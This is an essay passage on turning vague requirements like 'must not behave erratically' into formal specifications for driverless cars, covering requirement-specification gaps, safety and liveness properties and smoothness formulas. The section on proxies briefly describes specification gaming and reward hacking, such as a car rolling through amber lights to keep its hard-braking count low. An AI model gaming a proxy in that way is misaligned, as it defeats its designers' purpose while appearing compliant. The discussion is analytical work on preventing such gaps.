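# Formal specification of vague safety requirements, and the gaps that tightening a specification can open

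## Requirements, specifications and the difference between them

An informal requirement is a statement in ordinary language of what people want from a system. A formal specification is a statement with an exact meaning, such as a logical formula or a scoring rule, against which engineers can check or score the system's behaviour. Proofs, automated tests and training procedures all need exact statements, but the people who regulate, buy or ride in a machine mostly give informal requirements. Somebody therefore has to translate the requirements into specifications, and the translation can be wrong even if every later step is done correctly.

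A manufacturer, a regulator and a passenger might all agree that a driverless car "must not behave erratically", and most people would recognise a flagrant case. But a computer cannot check a drive against that requirement until someone decides what counts as erratic: sudden braking, weaving within the lane, or perhaps hesitation at a junction. The word is vague because it has borderline cases. It also has what philosophers call open texture, meaning that a case nobody imagined may leave it undecided whether the word applies. Existing road law offers little help. In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout Britain's Highway Code would still produce an ambiguous set of specifications.

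### The world, the specification and the machine

Software engineers distinguish between what people want in the world, the specification, and the system that is supposed to meet that specification. Much of their vocabulary comes from Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who developed it in a series of papers from 1992 onwards. Zave sums up their position on requirements by saying that the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". People want something to happen on the road, rather than for a variable inside a computer to have a certain value.

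Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, illustrates the point with an automatic handbrake. A driver wants the brake to come off when she wants to start. The controller cannot sense a wish, but it can read a variable that represents engine speed and set a variable that operates the brake. The engineers therefore specify that whenever the engine-speed variable reads "up", the controller sets the brake variable to "off". To get from this rule back to what the driver wants, they need several assumptions about the surroundings. The variable must read "up" exactly when the engine really is speeding up, the engine must speed up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and she must press the accelerator exactly when she wants to start. Van Lamsweerde writes the whole argument as

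{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req

which means that the requirement follows if the machine meets its specification, the assumptions about the environment hold and the relevant facts about the domain (physical laws, for instance) are as the engineers believe.

When the air conditioning starts on a hot day, it raises the engine speed, and the handbrake releases although nobody has touched the pedal. The controller has met its specification. The fault lies in a false assumption about the environment, namely that engine speed rises only when the driver presses the pedal, and no inspection of the software would reveal it.

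Verification compares the machine with the specification, and can be done by mathematical proof because both can be described exactly. Engineers use the term validation for comparing the specification with what people want. This cannot be proved, because an exact statement of what people want would be another formal specification that itself needed validating. This regress ends only when the formal terms are explained in ordinary language. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that follows Zave and Jackson, defines a "designation" as an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the environment, and every formula about the world depends on such descriptions. Engineers validate a specification by reviewing the text, trying prototypes and working out its consequences. They can use logic to derive the consequences, but people have to judge whether they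 are acceptable.

### Permitted behaviour and acceptable behaviour

A simple diagram makes the possible mismatches precise. A behaviour here is one complete run of the system, described as a sequence of states. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. In the diagram, a rectangle contains every behaviour a car could show, and two circles overlap inside it. Circle A contains the behaviours that people find acceptable, and circle S contains those that the specification permits.

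Suppose the engineers try to capture "not erratic" with a single rule, that the car's speed never changes by more than 3 metres per second within any one second. Each of the four regions then contains at least one example.

| | Permitted (inside S) | Forbidden (outside S) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (inside A) | The car slows over 60 metres from 50 km/h and stops at a red light. | The car brakes with full force because a child has run into the road. |
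| Unacceptable (outside A) | The car drifts from one edge of its lane to the other, over and over, at a steady 50 km/h. | The car alternates between full throttle and hard braking on an empty road. |

The drifting car is in the gap, the unwanted behaviour that the specification permits (S without A). The emergency stop is an over-restriction, wanted behaviour that the specification forbids (A without S). One specification can have both faults, and a repair can replace one with the other. Van Lamsweerde suggests one possible repair, which is to release the handbrake only when the engine speeds up and the air conditioning is not the cause. If engineers implement this crudely, as "not while the air conditioning is on", the brake no longer releases by itself, but it also stays on when a driver wants to pull away with the air conditioning running.

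Let M be the set of behaviours that a particular machine can produce. Verification establishes that M lies inside S, but people want M to lie inside A. The first guarantees the second for every machine only if S itself lies inside A, which means the gap is empty. If there is a gap, a particular machine may still behave well because it happens to stay out of it. A human driver who obeyed the rule about changes of speed would not start weaving, since she has other reasons to keep straight. A program that searches for any behaviour satisfying the rule may weave unless someone has added a requirement to keep straight.

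Tightening a specification, for example by lowering the limit from 3 metres per second to 2, removes behaviours from S. This may increase the over-restriction, but it cannot add behaviours to the gap. The weaving car remains in the gap, however, and a stricter rule can make a machine more likely to produce one of the behaviours left there, for reasons that the mathematical results make exact.

The picture simplifies in two respects. Circle A should have a blurred edge, because "erratic" is vague. Also, some requirements, which computer scientists call hyperproperties, concern several runs at once and cannot be checked by inspecting a single run. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must take the shortest route. One run is enough to show whether the robot arrived, but showing whether a shorter route existed requires a comparison with other runs. "Erratic" can also describe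 behaviour across runs. A car that yields at a junction on Monday and pushes through the same junction in the same traffic on Tuesday may drive acceptably on each day and still seem erratic to its neighbours.

### Forms that a specification takes

The form closest to mathematics is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Manolios and Trefler credit Amir Pnueli with proposing it for systems that respond continually to their surroundings. Its basic operators are □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually"), U ("until") and X ("in the next state"). An example for the car, adapted from Sogokon and colleagues, is

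□ (distance to obstacle ≥ d_min)

or in words: at every moment, the car is at least the minimum safe distance from the obstacle. Operators can nest. The formula □(P → ◇Q) requires that whenever P happens, Q follows sooner or later, and ◇□P requires that P eventually becomes true and stays true. Some versions of the language, such as signal temporal logic, attach time limits, so that ◇ with the subscript [0,T] means "within T time units". The notation is precise but soon becomes hard to read. As a notorious example, Sogokon and colleagues cite the requirement that a lift, between the call and the opening of its doors at that floor, may arrive there at most twice. The English takes one sentence, while the formula is a long nest of "until" clauses whose correctness few readers could confirm at a glance.

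A test suite also works as a specification. For example, it could require the car to stop before the line in each of 200 simulated approaches to a junction. Anyone can run the suite and get the same result, but it allows the car to do anything in situations outside those 200.

Machine learning usually relies on a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does at each moment. Training then adjusts the system to raise the total. A reward function for driving might give one point for every metre towards the destination, subtract 100 for a collision, and subtract 2 for every second in which the speed changes by more than 3 metres per second. Such a rule scores behaviour without dividing it into permitted and forbidden. Two metres of progress offset one second of violent braking or acceleration, so a jerky drive scores higher than a smooth one whenever each jerky second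 brings more than two metres of extra progress. In the set picture, one can take S to be the behaviours with the highest totals, since training pushes towards those.

The last form is a written instruction, such as "drive smoothly and do not surprise other road users", for a system in which a language model makes the decisions. Strictly, this is still an informal requirement, because the engineer has left the interpretation to the machine. There is an exact specification only when a fixed procedure, such as a scoring program, determines whether the machine complied. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses the term more broadly. It describes specification in machine learning as the task of conveying to a system, by whatever means, what exactly its designers would like it to do.

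### "Never" and "eventually"

Computer scientists divide specifications into two basic kinds, and the division matters for any requirement that begins with "must not". A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. Under Alpern and Schneider's formal definitions, a property is a safety property if every behaviour that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "The car never hits anything" is a safety property because nothing that happens after a collision can undo the violation. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property because, however long the car has been driving, it could still arrive.

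"Safety" here is a technical term, narrower in some ways than the ordinary word. Sogokon and colleagues stress that what industry calls a safety requirement may include deadlines, various kinds of stability, eventually reaching some state, or the absence of oscillations.

A car that stays parked with its engine off never speeds, weaves, brakes hard or runs a red light. It satisfies every rule that forbids something a moving car might do, so adding more such rules would not exclude it. It also satisfies conditional rules such as "Whenever the car approaches a crossing, it slows down", because it never approaches a crossing. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The parked car satisfies all these rules because, under Alpern and Schneider's definition, a safety property cannot require that something eventually happen. "Must not behave erratically" reads most naturally as a "never" rule,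 so a car that never moves satisfies it too.

Engineers therefore pair safety properties with liveness properties. The common "reach-avoid" specification asks a vehicle to get from one place to another and to avoid obstacles on the way. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) set out to guarantee both safety and progress for all the vehicles in their framework. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the pairing is always possible in principle. Given a property P, let the safety part contain every behaviour whose finite beginnings can all be continued to satisfy P, and let the liveness part contain P together with everything outside the safety part. The two parts overlap in exactly P. The second part is a liveness property because any finite beginning either has a continuation in P or has none,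 in which case all its continuations fall outside the safety part and so belong to the liveness part.

Requiring that the car "eventually" arrives is weak in practice. A car that has sat in its bay for a year has not yet violated the requirement, and no finite test can show a violation. "The car arrives within 40 minutes" fails at an identifiable moment, so it technically counts as a safety property. This deadline rules out the parked car, but it also forbids a careful 45-minute drive through snow.

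### Proxies, gaming and Goodhart's law

Engineers cannot measure "erratic" directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. A plausible proxy is the number of hard-braking events per 100 kilometres. Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose, as a car would if it kept its braking count low by rolling through amber lights. When the specification is a reward or a test score, researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require cunning, because a blind search through possible behaviours can produce it. CSET compares the problem to King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for and regretted it.

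Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When nobody is scoring drivers, the careful ones may well make fewer hard stops. Once the reward depends on the number of hard stops, anything that lowers that number is rewarded, whether or not it is careful, so a low number is no longer reliable evidence of careful driving.

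### What different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence help show how gaps arise and whether tightening a specification closes them. Conceptual argument about words such as "careful" can show why an exact equivalent may not exist, but not how often this causes harm. Trying to write a formula for "not erratic" reveals particular behaviours that each version lets through, though a better author might have written a better version. Theorems hold whenever their assumptions do, so any dispute is about whether real systems meet those assumptions.

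The record of formal methods in road rules and working software is valuable because it includes successes, which collections of failures leave out. Controlled experiments give the best evidence of cause and effect, usually in a narrow setting, because researchers can change one property of a trained model and observe what happens to another. Accident investigations describe real harm in great detail, but each covers a single case with several causes that are hard to separate. Collected cases of machines finding solutions their designers had not foreseen prove that this happens. Because people collect the striking cases, measured rates are needed to show how common such solutions are.

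## Conceptual arguments: why informal requirements resist formalisation

"Erratic" is hard to define exactly for at least five reasons. The word is vague. People ordinarily use it assuming facts that may stop being true. Whether it applies depends on the circumstances, and people leave most of its exceptions unsaid. They also disagree about what they want. An engineer can deal with some of these problems by choosing numbers, but not all of them.

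### Vagueness and open texture

Imagine a thousand recordings of a car on the same straight, empty road. In the first, the car keeps exactly to the middle of its lane. In each later recording it wanders one millimetre further to either side, until in the last it swings almost a metre each way. The first drive is not erratic and the last one is, but nobody can point to the recording in which the steering becomes erratic. Philosophers call such a sequence a sorites series, and any vague word can produce one.

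A simple remedy for vagueness is to set a precise limit. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) give the example of agreeing to call a man "tall" if and only if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. An engineer can likewise rule that a car is weaving if it strays more than 30 centimetres from its line three times in ten seconds. The limit is arbitrary and will classify some almost identical drives differently, but anyone with the recording can apply it.

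This remedy does not work for open texture, an idea that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. He was attacking a crude form of the view that statements about the world can be conclusively verified. Suppose someone tries to verify that there is a cat next door by looking at the creature, stroking it and getting it to purr. If it later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying, nothing in the established use of "cat" settles whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann's other well-known example is a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes Waismann as writing that "a margin of uncertainty" will always remain, however carefully people define their terms.

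Shapiro and Roberts trace some of these cases to failed presuppositions. Adoption aside, speakers could once assume that the same woman produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. When medicine separated these roles, the meaning of "mother" did not settle which one mattered. Nobody could have prevented this by sharpening the definition a century earlier, because nobody knew where the doubt would arise. When a word is merely vague, people know which cases are doubtful and can decide where the boundary falls.

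Calling driving "erratic" assumes a human driver. Human drivers react to what they can see and hear, so a passenger who looks out of the window can usually find the reason for a sudden stop. Suppose a car brakes hard on a seemingly empty street because another vehicle has warned it by radio about a child behind a parked lorry. The car had a good reason to stop, but no passenger could have discovered it. With human drivers, people have never had to decide whether "erratic" means "without a reason" or "without a reason that others can see". They can decide now, or coin two terms, as people did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Either way, they revise the definition only after someone has thought of the case, and by then the car may already be on the road.

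Some philosophers reply that words such as "gold" refer to whatever underlying nature science discovers, so future research will settle the strange cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on the metaphysics behind this view. Even if the view is right about gold, it helps little with "erratic", because there is no reason to expect physics to discover an underlying nature of erratic driving.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term "open texture" into law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. A careful drafter could foresee all of these cases, so they illustrate vagueness at least as well as open texture. A delivery drone, which no drafter in Hart's day would have had in mind, is closer to what Waismann meant. What the rule covers also depends on its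 purpose. A council that wants a quiet park can admit bicycles, whereas one that wants to protect toddlers might not. Shapiro and Roberts make the same point about classification in general. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have better reason to group them with oranges. Likewise, "erratic" may mean jerky driving to a passenger who gets carsick and unpredictable driving to the driver behind.

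### Context, unstated exceptions and disagreement

Swerving across an empty road is erratic driving, but the same movement is right when a child has run in front of the car. No limit on the movement alone can separate the two cases, so the specification has to include the surroundings. This is possible if the car's sensors can detect them, and researchers have formalised several road rules this way. But somebody must first decide which features of the surroundings to represent.

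*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith 1985), a paper given at a symposium on accidental nuclear war, describes how that choice goes wrong at ordinary traffic lights. Some lights detect waiting cars by the metal in them, and a bicycle often contains too little iron to trigger the detector. Smith also once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights changed in favour of the cross traffic, because the timing was set for faster vehicles. These systems did respond to context, but they relied on a model of traffic that did not fit bicycles or tractors.

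Unstated exceptions cause a further difficulty. Smith imagines a buyer who wants a contract precise enough to guarantee satisfaction with any refrigerator that meets it. The buyer asks for an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a power consumption of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below 100 dollars and a volume of half a cubic metre. A refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or flings projectiles across the kitchen when opened could meet all these requirements, so such products are in the gap. The list is also over-restrictive. If the owner puts a running toaster inside a perfectly good refrigerator, turns the refrigerator upside down or unplugs it, the temperature leaves the permitted range and the refrigerator violates its specification. Contracts between people work despite such omissions because both sides read them with common sense.

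A rule that a car may "swerve only to avoid an obstacle" forbids it to move aside for an ambulance coming up behind, and permits a violent swerve around a drifting plastic bag. Engineers can add both cases, but they will think of more later. Michael Jackson, Zave's co-author, writes in *The meaning of requirements* (1997) that a general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, because an unbounded collection of considerations may bear on it.

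People often cannot list the exceptions to a rule even when they handle them well. A driving examiner may reliably recognise erratic steering without being able to state the rule she follows. Smith similarly observes that people sometimes act responsibly, but that this does not show they know what responsibility consists of. Human institutions allow for this. An army tells soldiers to obey their commander but can court-martial a soldier who follows an order to murder women and children. It relies on soldiers to judge when an unwritten exception applies.

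Requirements written in a stricter format can still have gaps. Adam Chlipala's *rewrite all the code all the time* discusses EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, a template whose capitalised keywords have rigorous meanings. In its vending machine example, WHILE stock remains, WHEN a customer presses the button and WHEN she inserts payment equal to the price, the machine SHALL dispense one item. The phrases between the keywords are still ordinary English. Read literally, the rule does not require the machine to dispense anything to a customer who inserts a coin worth more than the price. To find such gaps, Chlipala suggests imagining that a bitter competitor will write the program and read the specification as uncharitably as possible.

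Finally, people disagree about what they want. Smith traces an intention down a chain of command. The people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician writes a program to distinguish two volts from four on a particular wire. If a correct program is one that does what someone intended, we have to decide whose intention counts. The same problem arises in driving, where a cyclist wants the car to swing wide around her and a carsick passenger wants as little sideways movement as possible. A car that leaves two metres beside every cyclist on a busy road may seem considerate to the cyclists and erratic to the passenger, so anyone writing a single definition of "erratic" has to choose between their views.

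### What a proof establishes

Suppose that a team has worked through these difficulties and now has a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Smith argues that they have shown less than the phrase "proof of correctness" suggests, and his example is a program that factors numbers. The specification reads:

Given a number C, produce A and B such that A × B = C.

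A programmer writes a program, proves that it satisfies this specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer wanted factors other than 1 and the number itself, and forgot to say so. She tightens the specification by adding that A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1. The next program returns −1 and −14, which satisfies the new specification but is still not what she wanted.

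The example can go further than Smith takes it. If the programmer requires both answers to be greater than 1, 4 and 3.5 still qualify for 14. If she also requires whole numbers, the specification excludes every bad answer for 14, but no answer for 13 can satisfy it, because 13 is prime.

The example is useful because it shows that unstated conditions alone can cause a failure. It contains no vague words, multiplication is exact, everyone agrees on what the programmer wanted, and the environment plays no part.

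Smith argues that a proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions are compatible. When they conflict, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program, and in practice people usually adjust both. He therefore thinks computer scientists should speak of "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He still values these proofs, because trying to construct one forces people to spell out their assumptions and often exposes simple mistakes. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) had already prefaced a critique of program verification with a challenge from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. When someone proposed replacing his intuitive notion of logical correctness with a precise definition, Rosser asked, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" A formal answer would only restart the regress that prevents engineers from proving a specification valid. This argument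 concerns what any proof can compare, whereas claimed proofs that nobody can fully specify "harm" depend on particular mathematical assumptions.

Smith adds that a program and its specification share a model of the world, which may be wrong. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat doubted it because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The program had worked correctly in terms of its model, but the designers had not allowed for the moon. A formal specification based on the same model would have omitted the moon too, and a proof that the program met it would still have succeeded. A simulation would not have helped either, because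 programmers build simulations from such models. Mathematicians have a precise theory of how a description relates to a model, but Smith saw no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world.

### Building a narrow bridge to the world

Jackson and Zave agree that the difficulty lies between the formal description and the world, but they offer a way to manage it. In their scheme a specification, unlike a requirement, may mention only events and states that the machine shares with its environment. A key press is one such event, and engineers design keyboard circuitry to leave no doubt about whether someone pressed the key. But there can be real doubt about whether one car hit another. Jackson therefore sees no fundamental obstacle to demanding exact specifications, and locates the fundamental difficulty in the requirements.

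The restriction to shared events also means that a machine cannot satisfy some requirements, even when they are stated exactly. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if she gets out before reaching her floor. This requirement is easy to write as a formula, but conventional lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program can satisfy it. The same problem might arise if someone defines an erratic manoeuvre as one whose reason the passengers cannot see. The car's cameras show the street, but they may not show what each passenger has noticed.

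Jackson uses the term "designations" for the informal descriptions that tie formulas to the world, and recommends choosing as basic terms only things that people can recognise reliably. "Flight" fails this test because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same heavily booked shuttle flight at once. Jackson instead designates "plane", "take-off" and "landing", which are much easier to recognise, and defines a "trip" as a take-off together with the next landing of the same plane. An engineer could treat driving the same way, designating the car's position and the edges of the lane and then defining "weave" in terms of them. Jackson stresses that such a definition adds convenience but no new connection to reality. People still have to judge whether weaving, as defined, is what they objected to.

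Missing designations can do harm. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicator showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator responded to whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that operated the valve, not to the valve's position. Jackson lists the misleading indicator as a contributory cause of the accident, and argues that the lack of an explicit designation for "the valve is shut" made the mistake easy.

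No designation is perfect. Jackson's example, "x is the genetic mother of y", excludes stepmothers and adoptive mothers, but would fail if genetic engineering combined the inheritance of two mothers in one child. He asks only that a designation be good enough for the world as it is and will be during the system's working life. So a claim that the system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than the match between the terms and the things they refer to.

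Smith and Jackson agree that a proof about a description cannot establish that the description matches the world. Jackson treats the mismatch as an error that careful engineers can keep small. Smith was considering computers that might launch missiles within seconds, where a single overlooked case could be catastrophic and realistic testing is impossible. How much the argument matters for a particular system therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether people could notice and correct it. A post by egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing, discusses both men alongside the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who makes the stronger claim that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Only a record of accidents could support this claim, because it is about frequency.

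### Systems with no agreed specification

The arguments so far have assumed that people want something definite, even if they cannot write it down. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay that grew out of a talk in late 2024, Mike Dodds of the formal-methods company Galois denies this for most systems. He argues that humanity could verify GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year by spending enormous sums, because researchers already know what a correct compiler does and have verified one. But money might not be enough to verify a web browser, because nobody can say formally what a browser is.

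Dodds lists features that useful formal specifications often have. They are mathematically clean, easy to reason about, and change little when the system does. They also draw a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, and designers and users agree on what should happen at that boundary. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) fit this description, and formal verification has had its best-known successes with them. The requirement "must not behave erratically" fits poorly, because whether behaviour counts as erratic depends on what else is happening on the street, and the people affected disagree about it.

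Dodds's worked example is the PDF document format, which is hard to formalise even though it has a well-maintained standard, a huge stock of examples and many independent programs that read it. When a document fails to open, users tend to blame the PDF reader, so readers try to repair faulty files. Each does so slightly differently, so two readers may interpret the same file differently. In a large collection of PDFs, some are clearly good because they conform tightly to the standard, and some are clearly bad because someone built them to exploit a weakness, but Dodds reports that nobody can say whether the majority are good or bad. Galois spent several years formalising the format in a project for DARPA, the American defence research agency, and designed a new language for the purpose. The resulting specification matches neither what real PDF readers do nor what Galois thinks they should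 do.

The case is persuasive because the conditions were so favourable, but a single project cannot show that no coherent specification of PDF is possible. A specification that counted only strictly conforming files as PDFs would be coherent, though it would exclude most of the files in such a collection. Dodds has therefore shown only that an acceptable specification is hard to find, and perhaps impossible at present.

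Dodds's experience with clients supports the wider claim. A client asked for a specification may produce two slides or 7,000 pages of prose. When Galois finds that the system departs from the document, the client often replies that the difference doesn't matter, or that the rule changed six months ago. When Dodds asks whether the system should permit some unusual behaviour, the client often has not thought about the situation. The analyst then has no hidden intention to uncover, and somebody has to decide for the first time what the system should do. These are one consultant's recollections, told partly for laughs, but they describe a kind of decision that the idea of "capturing" a requirement leaves out.

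Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is more hopeful and expects artificial intelligence to make formal verification mainstream, with people stating the properties they want and machines producing both the code and the proof. He concedes that writing a specification takes expertise, but says it is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and he considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable. Dodds also expects proofs to become easy to produce, but thinks engineers would then quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and get stuck. Kleppmann is right that specifying such systems takes less work than writing their proofs by hand, but this does not answer Dodds's worry about browsers, where the obstacle is deciding what the specification should contain.

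The number of decisions also grows quickly. Chlipala points out that when a specification has N distinct concerns, a proof may have to treat the interaction of every pair separately, which takes on the order of N² cases. Five concerns form 10 pairs, and 20 form 190. A rule to brake gently conflicts with a rule to stop for a child, and a rule to keep to the centre of the lane conflicts with a rule to leave room for cyclists. Somebody has to settle each conflict, which makes the program and its proof more complicated. N² is only a rough guide, because many pairs never interact, such as headlights and tyre pressure, while some difficulties appear only when three rules meet, for example when a car crosses the centre line to pass a cyclist as an ambulance approaches.

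### How far stipulation and larger proofs help

Engineers and legislators often formalise vague requirements successfully, so vagueness does not rule out formalisation. A limit of 50 km/h only approximates "too fast", since that speed may be reckless outside a school in fog but harmless on a wide, empty road. The limit works because instruments can measure speed, drivers know in advance what the rule requires, and the public accepts that it will sometimes give the wrong result. British law also keeps a separate, deliberately vague offence of careless driving, which covers people who drive badly within the limit.

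Memory safety is a comparable success in software. Programmers disagree about exactly what the term covers, but the compiler for the Rust programming language enforces a workable version of it. Dodds summarises the guarantee as the absence of memory errors. A program with this guarantee can still miscalculate a bill, so programmers also test it.

In both examples, people accepted a narrow rule in place of a broad word and kept another way to handle what the rule missed. A machine that searches for any behaviour its specification permits has no such fallback unless someone provides one.

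In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala replies that proving more can make the specification easier to get right. Suppose engineers verify a C program. Their proof relies on a formal account of what C programs mean, and a mistake in that account could make the proof worthless. If they also verify the compiler and prove a theorem about the finished machine code, the account of C becomes an intermediate step. A mistake in it will either block the larger proof or not matter for the larger goal, so nobody has to trust the account any longer.

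The reply works for requirements that are only a means to something else. If people disliked erratic driving solely because it causes collisions, engineers could try to prove that the whole traffic system is free of collisions, without defining "erratic". But the proof would need a model of how other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians react to odd steering, and Chlipala himself warns against putting anything as complicated as human beings into a specification. Passengers also object to being frightened, even when the car hits nothing. For them, "not erratic" is part of the final goal rather than an intermediate step, so engineers would have to define it even in a larger proof.

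Chlipala also replies that people can change the world instead of the specification. He expects economic pressure to simplify the parts of life that people automate, and these simplified areas to grow and merge. For example, "erratic" would be much easier to define for driverless shuttles on a closed track with no cyclists or parked lorries. One reader objected that Chlipala had left out the limits of such areas and the continual work of maintaining them.

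Dependence on context is therefore manageable where the machine can sense the relevant facts, and more so where people have simplified the surroundings. None of the replies removes open texture, but it is mostly a reason to keep revising a specification, and in a stable setting engineers can often meet Jackson's standard of "good enough for the system's working life". No technique will remove disagreement either, so someone with the authority to choose between the cyclist and the passenger has to make that choice.

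Unstated exceptions are the hardest obstacle to remove. Defining terms more precisely does not reveal them, as the factoring example shows, and a larger proof helps only if its outermost specification is free of them. Engineers can find more exceptions by searching harder or by imagining Chlipala's hostile competitor, but they have no way to test whether the list is complete.

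## Turning "must not behave erratically" into a formula

Engineers can make "not erratic" exact by limiting how fast the car's motion or commands change, making the car wait before it reacts sharply, or comparing it with human drivers. The car that weaves within its lane is a useful test of the resulting formulas. Suppose it swings half a metre left of the lane's centre and then half a metre right, repeating this every ten seconds for an hour on a straight, empty road.

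### Limits on acceleration, jerk and changes of command

The most direct formula caps how hard the car may accelerate and how suddenly its acceleration may change:

□ (|a| ≤ a_max ∧ |j| ≤ j_max)

Here a is the acceleration, j is the jerk (the rate at which the acceleration changes), and a_max and j_max are their limits. The vertical bars mean size regardless of direction, so braking counts as acceleration too, and ∧ means "and".

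*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that limits speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration, and forward and sideways jerk. Its "normal" limits are based on what seated passengers tolerate, and its "aggressive" limits on the extremes of observed human driving. The driving simulators it examines have no such limits. In one of them, a controller can switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second, which the formula rightly forbids, and trained controllers learn to avoid collisions by braking and steering abruptly at the last moment.

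The weaving car passes easily because its sideways acceleration peaks at about 0.2 m/s² and its jerk at about 0.12 m/s³, much less than a passenger feels in an ordinary bend. Yet a comfort limit of 3 m/s² forbids a car from braking fully to avoid a child in the road.

A second formula limits the commands instead of the motion:

‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖ ≤ ε at every time step t

Here u_t is the command that the controller issues at step t, such as a steering angle. The double bars measure the size of the difference, and ε is the largest permitted change. If the command is an acceleration, the formula limits jerk, since a change of 0.4 m/s² every tenth of a second is a jerk of 4 m/s³. The formula rightly rules out a steering wheel that twitches left and right ten times a second, but it also rules out turning the wheel sharply to avoid a child.

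The limit on changes does not restrict how large a command may become. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) notes this weakness in penalties on changes in command, and adds a preference for staying near the thrust needed to hover. Without a similar addition, a car could reach full throttle in small steps and stay there while driving through a town.

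The formula also confuses zigzags with steady turns, as Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that one car's steering angle goes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 degrees and another's goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Both change by one degree at every step, so the formula treats them alike. Lee and colleagues instead compare each change with the one before:

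‖(u_{t+1} − u_t) − (u_t − u_{t−1})‖ ≤ ε

The zigzag now scores 2 at every step and the steady turn scores 0. This separates the two, but a car that turns its wheel at a constant rate until it leaves the road also scores 0. The slow weave still passes because its steering changes gradually.

### Lipschitz bounds

Sensors are noisy, and a good controller should not react very differently to two almost identical readings. A Lipschitz bound states this exactly:

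d(π(s₁), π(s₂)) ≤ K · d(s₁, s₂) for all states s₁ and s₂

A state s describes the car and its surroundings, the policy π is the rule that turns a state into a command, and d measures how far apart two states or two commands are. K is the Lipschitz constant, and the smaller it is, the less the command can change for a given change in state. The bound rules out a lurch caused by a camera placing the lane marking three centimetres too far to the left. Researchers have used similar bounds to make image classifiers robust to small changes in a picture.

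A car that issues the same command for every input satisfies the bound with K = 0. The weaving car can satisfy it too. If its controller accelerates it sideways towards the centre of the lane by 0.4 m/s² for every metre of distance from the centre, nearby positions get similar commands, and the bound holds with K = 0.4. But the car is still moving sideways when it reaches the centre, so it overshoots. With no damping, it swings from side to side forever, completing a full cycle about every ten seconds.

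The bound also forbids some decisions that have to be abrupt. Suppose an obstacle stands ahead with room on both sides. If it is slightly to the left, the car should pass on the right, and if it is slightly to the right, the car should pass on the left. Suppose also that passing on either side requires at least 5 degrees of steering, and that K is 50 degrees per metre. The command must change by at least 10 degrees between the two cases, so the obstacle's position must shift by at least 20 centimetres. For positions within that band, the car steers too little to clear the obstacle. A larger K narrows the band, but no finite K removes it, because the command has to pass through zero somewhere. The car can avoid the obstacle only by braking or by treating its earlier choice of side as part of the state.

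A single K for every state is called a global bound. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) explain that a global bound can rule out the best policy, since no single constant suits every region. A local bound gives each neighbourhood of states its own constant. It could allow quick reactions near a junction and require gentle ones on a motorway, but somebody has to decide where each neighbourhood ends.

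### Waiting for confirmation

Some erratic behaviour consists of sharp reactions to things that are not there. To prevent it, engineers can require the sensors to report a hazard continuously for some time before the car reacts sharply:

□ (|a| > a_s → ⊟_[0,τ] H)

Here a_s is the acceleration above which a manoeuvre counts as sharp, H means that the sensors report a hazard, and ⊟ with the subscript [0,τ] means "at every moment of the last τ seconds". The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a delay of this kind in its software.

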